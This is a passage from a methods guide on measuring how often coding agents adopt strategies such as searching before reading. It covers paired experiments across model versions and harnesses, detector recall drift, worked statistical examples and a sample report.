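To show that the strategy causes the gain, a tester has to change whether the model uses it. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) does this for tests that coding agents write themselves. The researchers ran four models on 500 repair tasks with revised prompts and paired each run with the same model's original run on the same task. If the revised prompt changed the outcome of 60 of a model's 500 tasks, the split between gains and losses would have to be at least 39 to 21 for p to fall below 0.05. That is a net change of 3.6 percentage points, and smaller effects could easily go undetected.

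Blocking a strategy is usually more reliable than prompting the model not to use it, because a model can ignore an instruction and the new wording may change other behaviour. But the tester has to block every way of carrying out the strategy. If the harness removes the search tool but leaves Python available, the model can still search with a line of code.

In the example, suppose blocking search has these effects:

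| | Old version | New version | New version's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search allowed | 55% | 68% | 13 points |
| Search blocked | 52% | 60% | 8 points |
| Loss from blocking | 3 points | 8 points | 5 points |

Search accounts for an estimated 5 points of the new version's 13-point lead. If the old version searched in 30% of runs and the new one in 60%, the loss is about 10 points per searching run for the old version (3 / 0.30) and 13 for the new one (8 / 0.60). This assumes that blocking affected only the runs that would have searched.

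With 500 independent runs per condition, however, the 95% margin of error on those 5 points is about 9 points either way, and reducing it to 4 would take about 2,300. The new version's own loss of 8 points has a margin of about 6, so it is probably real. Showing that a strategy helps the new version therefore takes far fewer runs than showing that it explains the improvement between versions.

### Running both versions in both harnesses

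A new model often arrives with a new harness, so the tester should run the old and new snapshots in both harnesses. All four combinations should be run during the same period, with the same tasks, the same effort setting and several runs per task. Repeating one combination provides the A/A baseline, and running the repeat last also picks up any change in the service during the experiment. The tester should also report calls and tokens per run, because matching effort labels isn't enough.

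The same model can behave very differently in different harnesses. In one experiment in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), Qwen3-8B made 50.4 calls per run to read code in one harness and 17.3 in another. The numbers of other calls were much closer, at 23.4 and 26.2 per run.

Suppose the search example gives these adoption rates:

| | Old harness | New harness | Effect of the new harness |
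|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| New version | 25% | 60% | +35 points |
| Effect of the new version | +5 points | +30 points | |

Someone who compared only the two products as sold would see a rise from 20% to 60% and might credit the model with all 40 points. Changing only the model adds 5 points and changing only the harness adds 10. The other 25 appear only when both change, which is the interaction:

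60 − 25 − 30 + 20 = 25

The new harness may have a search tool in a format the developer used when training the new version. There is no single correct way to divide those 25 points between model and harness, so a report should give all four rates. With 500 independent runs for each combination, the margin of error on the interaction is about 8 points either way. Resampling whole tasks would give a more trustworthy interval.

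Interactions are common in scores as well. On one set of tasks in the medical study by Wang and colleagues, Hermes was the best harness for three models, Claude Code for a fourth and Codex for a fifth. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that the highest-scoring harness varied across collections of tasks for four of five models.

The tester also has to check what started each search. *Finding the Right Fit* proposes labelling every important step as started by the model, by the model after a message from the harness, or by the harness. If the new harness automatically searches each file, or sends a reminder to search, the 60% doesn't measure how often the model uses the strategy uninstructed.

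### Detector drift

A fixed rule can make a strategy seem to disappear if the new version carries it out with a different command. Opus 4.7's switch to `sed -n` for reading files may be an example.

Suppose the rule in the search example matches the command `grep`, but the new version mostly searches with Python. In the new harness, the rule flags 150 of the old version's 500 runs and 30 of the new version's 500, an apparent fall from 30% to 6%. To check this, the tester reads every flagged run and 100 random unflagged runs from each version.

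| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged runs | 150 | 30 |
| Flagged runs that contain a search | 147 | 27 |
| Unflagged runs | 350 | 470 |
| Searches found in 100 unflagged runs | 1 | 58 |
| Estimated searches among all unflagged runs | 3.5 | 273 |
| Estimated adoption rate | 30% | 60% |

Adoption doubled, and the rule's recall fell from 98% for the old version to 9% for the new one. The 60% adoption estimate is uncertain, since finding 58 searches in a sample of 100 is compatible with a rate from about 51% to 69%.

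Agreement with human labels doesn't reveal recall. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) detected whether an agent acted on a remembered fact, such as an agreed refund, with a rule that searched its tool calls for the exact value. The rule agreed with a human reader on 93 of 100 cases, with a kappa of 0.63. All seven errors were missed uses, typically because the agent had reformatted the value. These figures are consistent with the rule finding either 86 of 93 uses, a recall of 92%, or 7 of 14, a recall of 50%. If a later model version reformatted values more often, the rule would miss more uses, and the agent would seem to use its memory less.

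A tester can recheck a detector for each new version in five steps:

1. Define the strategy by what the model accomplishes, such as "looks for a term in a file before displaying any of its text", and not by a command.
2. Sample flagged and unflagged runs from every combination of version and harness. Two people label them without knowing the version or what the rule found.
3. Calculate precision and recall separately for each combination.
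4. If recall has dropped, add the missing commands to the rule and run the new rule on all the trajectories, old ones included.
5. Check the revised rule on runs that nobody used to write it.

Badertdinov and Golubev followed the last step when they checked their parser, excluding all 1,475 trajectories they had used to develop it. But they checked only the labels of individual calls, not how many actions the parser missed or whether it correctly handled sequences, such as searching before reading.

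Relabelling the old version will often give a different rate from the published one, because the revised rule can also find cases the first rule missed. A report should give the old version's rate under both rules, so that readers can connect the new rate to earlier reports.

When the detector is a judging model, changing the judge also means relabelling everything. Huang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra judge whether agents had saved the right information, then had GPT-6.1 Sol repeat all the judgements. The two models agreed about 99% of the time. As the researchers point out, this shows that the judgements are consistent but doesn't independently validate them.

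### Two changes between releases

#### Searching past records

Huang and colleagues ran 20 models in one harness on 352 tasks across 18 applications. The agents could save notes for later tasks and search the records of earlier ones. GPT-5.4 called the tools for past records an average of 0.14 times per task, while GPT-5.5 called them 6.41 times. Four OpenAI models, including these two, averaged between 13.07 and 13.81 calls per task to the application itself, so GPT-5.5's extra searches did not replace its other work.

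These averages put limits on the adoption rates. GPT-5.4 searched past records in at most 14% of tasks. The harness allowed 30 such calls per task, so if the counts respect that cap, GPT-5.5 must have searched in at least 21% of tasks (6.41 / 30). Adoption therefore rose, by somewhere between 7 and 100 points. (The percentages give each application equal weight, as the averages do.)

It is less clear whether the searches were uninstructed. The prompt instructed agents to save what they learned, and one published task instructs them to retain information to avoid repeated reading. That task doesn't mention searching past records, though the harness's own prompt or tool descriptions may.

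The study also can't show how much the searches helped. GPT-5.5's average task score was 66.2 when it kept its notes and records and 20.6 when the harness cleared them after each task. For GPT-5.4, the scores were 15.0 and 0.1. Because the harness cleared notes and records together, the searches may account for much or little of the difference. In one published example, GPT-5.5 corrected an outdated note without using the tools for past records, then reused the note in five later tasks. Removing those tools while leaving the notes in place would separate the two effects.

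The comparison is also limited because each model went through each application only once, with its notes and records kept, so there is no A/A baseline. Tasks within an application depend on each other, so there are at most 18 independent series. GPT-5.5 helped develop the applications, which may have favoured it. Chance is still unlikely to explain a 46-fold difference in calls, but these data support only the claim about adoption.

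#### Invented fields in an edit tool

In *Better Models*, the software developer Armin Ronacher describes a change for the worse. In Pi, a coding harness, a model edits a file by sending a list of replacements, each with the old text and the new text. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added fields that don't exist, such as `requireUnique` or `matchCase`, which older Claude models didn't do. Pi rejected these calls and prompted the model to retry, even though the replacement text was correct in the cases Ronacher inspected.

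The errors depended heavily on context. Simple requests to edit a file never produced them, but when Ronacher continued one user's recorded session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the record halved the failure rate, and a strict mode that prevents the model from writing unlisted fields eliminated the errors. The 20% rate therefore applies to one difficult session and is probably much higher than the rate in ordinary use.

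Ronacher's method is useful for comparing versions because each version continues from the same point in the same session. A tester can then repeat a rare situation many times instead of waiting for it to occur. But the recorded history may suit the version that produced it, so the tester should use sessions from both versions.

The invented fields are a habit rather than a strategy because they don't serve the task, but they can still distort counts of strategies. If 20% of edit calls fail and the model retries until one works, it makes an average of 1.25 calls per completed edit. A tester who counted attempts would therefore count 25% more edits than the model completed.

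The effect also depends on the harness. According to Ronacher, Claude Code silently discards unknown fields, so the same habit would cause no failed calls there. Ronacher suspects that this tolerance caused the habit, because a model trained in such a harness would still earn rewards for slightly malformed calls. That is plausible but untested, since Anthropic doesn't publish its training environments. A researcher could test this by training two copies of an open model, one in a strict harness and one in a tolerant one.

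### What developers' reports provide

Developers publish a system card or model card with many releases, and these documents often include benchmark scores. Some, like Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, include scores both with and without tools.

Scores from separate cards can be a poor basis for comparing releases. Gupta and colleagues list developers' published scores on Deep-SWE, the benchmark of larger coding tasks, next to their own results from one harness.

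| Releases | Developer's cards | One shared harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | 68.8% to 74.2% (+5.4) | 72.6% to 74.3% (+1.8) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol | 72.7% to 68.8% (−3.9) | 72.6% to 76.1% (+3.5) |

The cards show a decline from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol, but the shared harness shows an improvement. Changes in the shared harness have a margin of error of about 5 points, so neither improvement there is certain. The developers may have changed harnesses or settings between cards.

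A score also doesn't show which strategies produced it. Developers are best placed to measure the strategies, because they can keep running old snapshots after withdrawing them from the public. A card that gave adoption rates for the previous and new versions in both harnesses would be far more informative about behaviour than another benchmark score.

### What to record

A report on a strategy should let another tester repeat the comparison or recount the old runs. It should record:

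- **The snapshot.** The report needs the exact version requested and the version named in each response. When Huang and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol as a judge, 81% of the valid responses named the model, and the rest carried only an identifier that outsiders can't interpret. Ronacher didn't test Claude Fable because Anthropic's safety classifiers might have switched the session to Opus without notice.
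- **The harness and all guidance.** This includes the harness version, system prompt, tool definitions, error messages and any strict mode for tool calls.
- **Effort and limits.** Gupta and colleagues found that removing the time and memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised Opus 4.6's score from 73.9% to 83.1%. A limit can also cut off strategies that come late in a run, such as final checks.
- **Tasks and runs.** The report should give the dates, the number of runs per task, every failed or excluded run, and whether the tester chose the strategy before seeing the results. Mishra and Mishra published their hypotheses before running their experiments.
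- **The strategy and detector.** Readers need the definition, the denominator, the rule or judge's instructions, and the precision and recall for each version.
- **The comparisons.** These are the rates for all four combinations, the A/A result, and the score with the strategy blocked.
- **The trajectories.** In their survey of agent logs, Wang and colleagues distinguish records that merely name an operation from those that keep its inputs and results. Relabelling requires the full inputs and results. The survey also lists timestamps, token use, permissions and any reasoning that the model displayed. Permissions matter because a model can't adopt a strategy that the harness forbids.

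### Retired models

Once a developer withdraws a model, outsiders can't run it, and archived trajectories become their only record of its behaviour. Testers can still apply a revised detector to those trajectories. They can also run the new version on the same tasks in the archived harness, so that both versions' rates come from the same harness.

If the old version was retired before anyone ran it in the new harness, its rate there is missing. In the search example, the tester would know both rates in the old harness, 20% for the old version and 25% for the new. In the new harness, the tester would know the new version's 60% but not the old version's 30%. The tester could still report the 5-point difference in the old harness, but couldn't tell whether the new harness would also have raised the old version's rate to 60%, in which case the two versions would behave the same there. Archived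 runs also can't show how much worse the old version would have done with search blocked, unless someone tested that before its retirement.

Conditions may also have changed since the archived runs, since websites change and a newly built container may install different software. To check for this, a tester can rerun a third model that has public weights and was originally run alongside the retired one. If its rate is unchanged, the comparison with the archive is more credible. If its rate has shifted, the tester shouldn't simply subtract the shift from the other results, because two models may respond differently to the same change.

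Archived runs are sometimes labelled with only a product name. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) describes how to check which model is working inside a coding harness, using 272 measurements of behaviour over six trajectories. These include the order of reading, editing and testing, how the model recovers from errors, and how much it varies between runs. A method like this might identify an unnamed snapshot if reference runs of the candidates exist. But it would be circular to identify a version by its habits and then present those habits as evidence of how the version behaves.

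The best time to fill these gaps is before a model is retired. A tester can run the model in the newest harness, repeat one combination as an A/A test, block the most important strategies, and save every trajectory.

### A completed sample report

This report uses the invented search example and requires 3,500 runs: 2,000 for the four combinations, 500 for the A/A repeat and 1,000 with search blocked. The intervals come from resampling whole tasks, so they may differ from the earlier estimates for independent runs.

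| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Strategy | Looking for a term in a file before displaying any of its text |
| Snapshots | Example 1 (3 March 2026) and Example 2 (14 September 2026), confirmed in every response |
| Harnesses | Version 1.8 and version 2.0, both with internet access off |
| Guidance | Neither harness mentions searching first or searches automatically. Version 2.0 adds a search tool. Full text attached |
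| Effort and limits | "High" for both snapshots, with 100 calls and 30 minutes per run. No run reached a limit |
| Calls per run in version 2.0 | Example 1: 14.2. Example 2: 13.6 |
| Tasks and runs | 100 tasks with one long file each, five runs per task, 1–9 October 2026. No exclusions. Strategy chosen in advance |
| Denominator | Runs, each with one occasion to search |
| Detector | Rule 2, which covers `grep`, the new search tool and Python searches |
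| Detector check | 200 new runs per snapshot, half from each harness, labelled by two people. Example 1: precision 97%, recall 96%. Example 2: precision 96%, recall 94%. Recall was similar in both harnesses |
| Earlier detector | Rule 1 covered only `grep`. In version 2.0 it gave 30% for Example 1 and 6% for Example 2 |
| Adoption in version 1.8 | 20% to 25%, a change of +5 points (−2 to +12) |
| Adoption in version 2.0 | 30% to 60%, a change of +30 points (+22 to +38) |
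| Interaction | 25 points (14 to 36) |
| A/A test | Example 1 in version 1.8, repeated last: 20% and 22% |
| Score in version 2.0 | Example 1: 55%. Example 2: 68% |
| Score with search blocked | Example 1: 52%, a loss of 3 points (−4 to 10). Example 2: 60%, a loss of 8 points (1 to 15) |
| Share of the 13-point lead due to search | 5 points (−5 to 15) |
| Adopts it more often? | Yes in version 2.0, unclear in version 1.8 |
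| Gains more when it does? | Not established. The estimated gains per searching run are 13 and 10 points, with wide margins |
| Gains because of it? | Yes for Example 2's own score in version 2.0. Not established for its lead over Example 1 |
| Archive | All 3,500 trajectories, with full tool inputs and results, both rules and the human labels |
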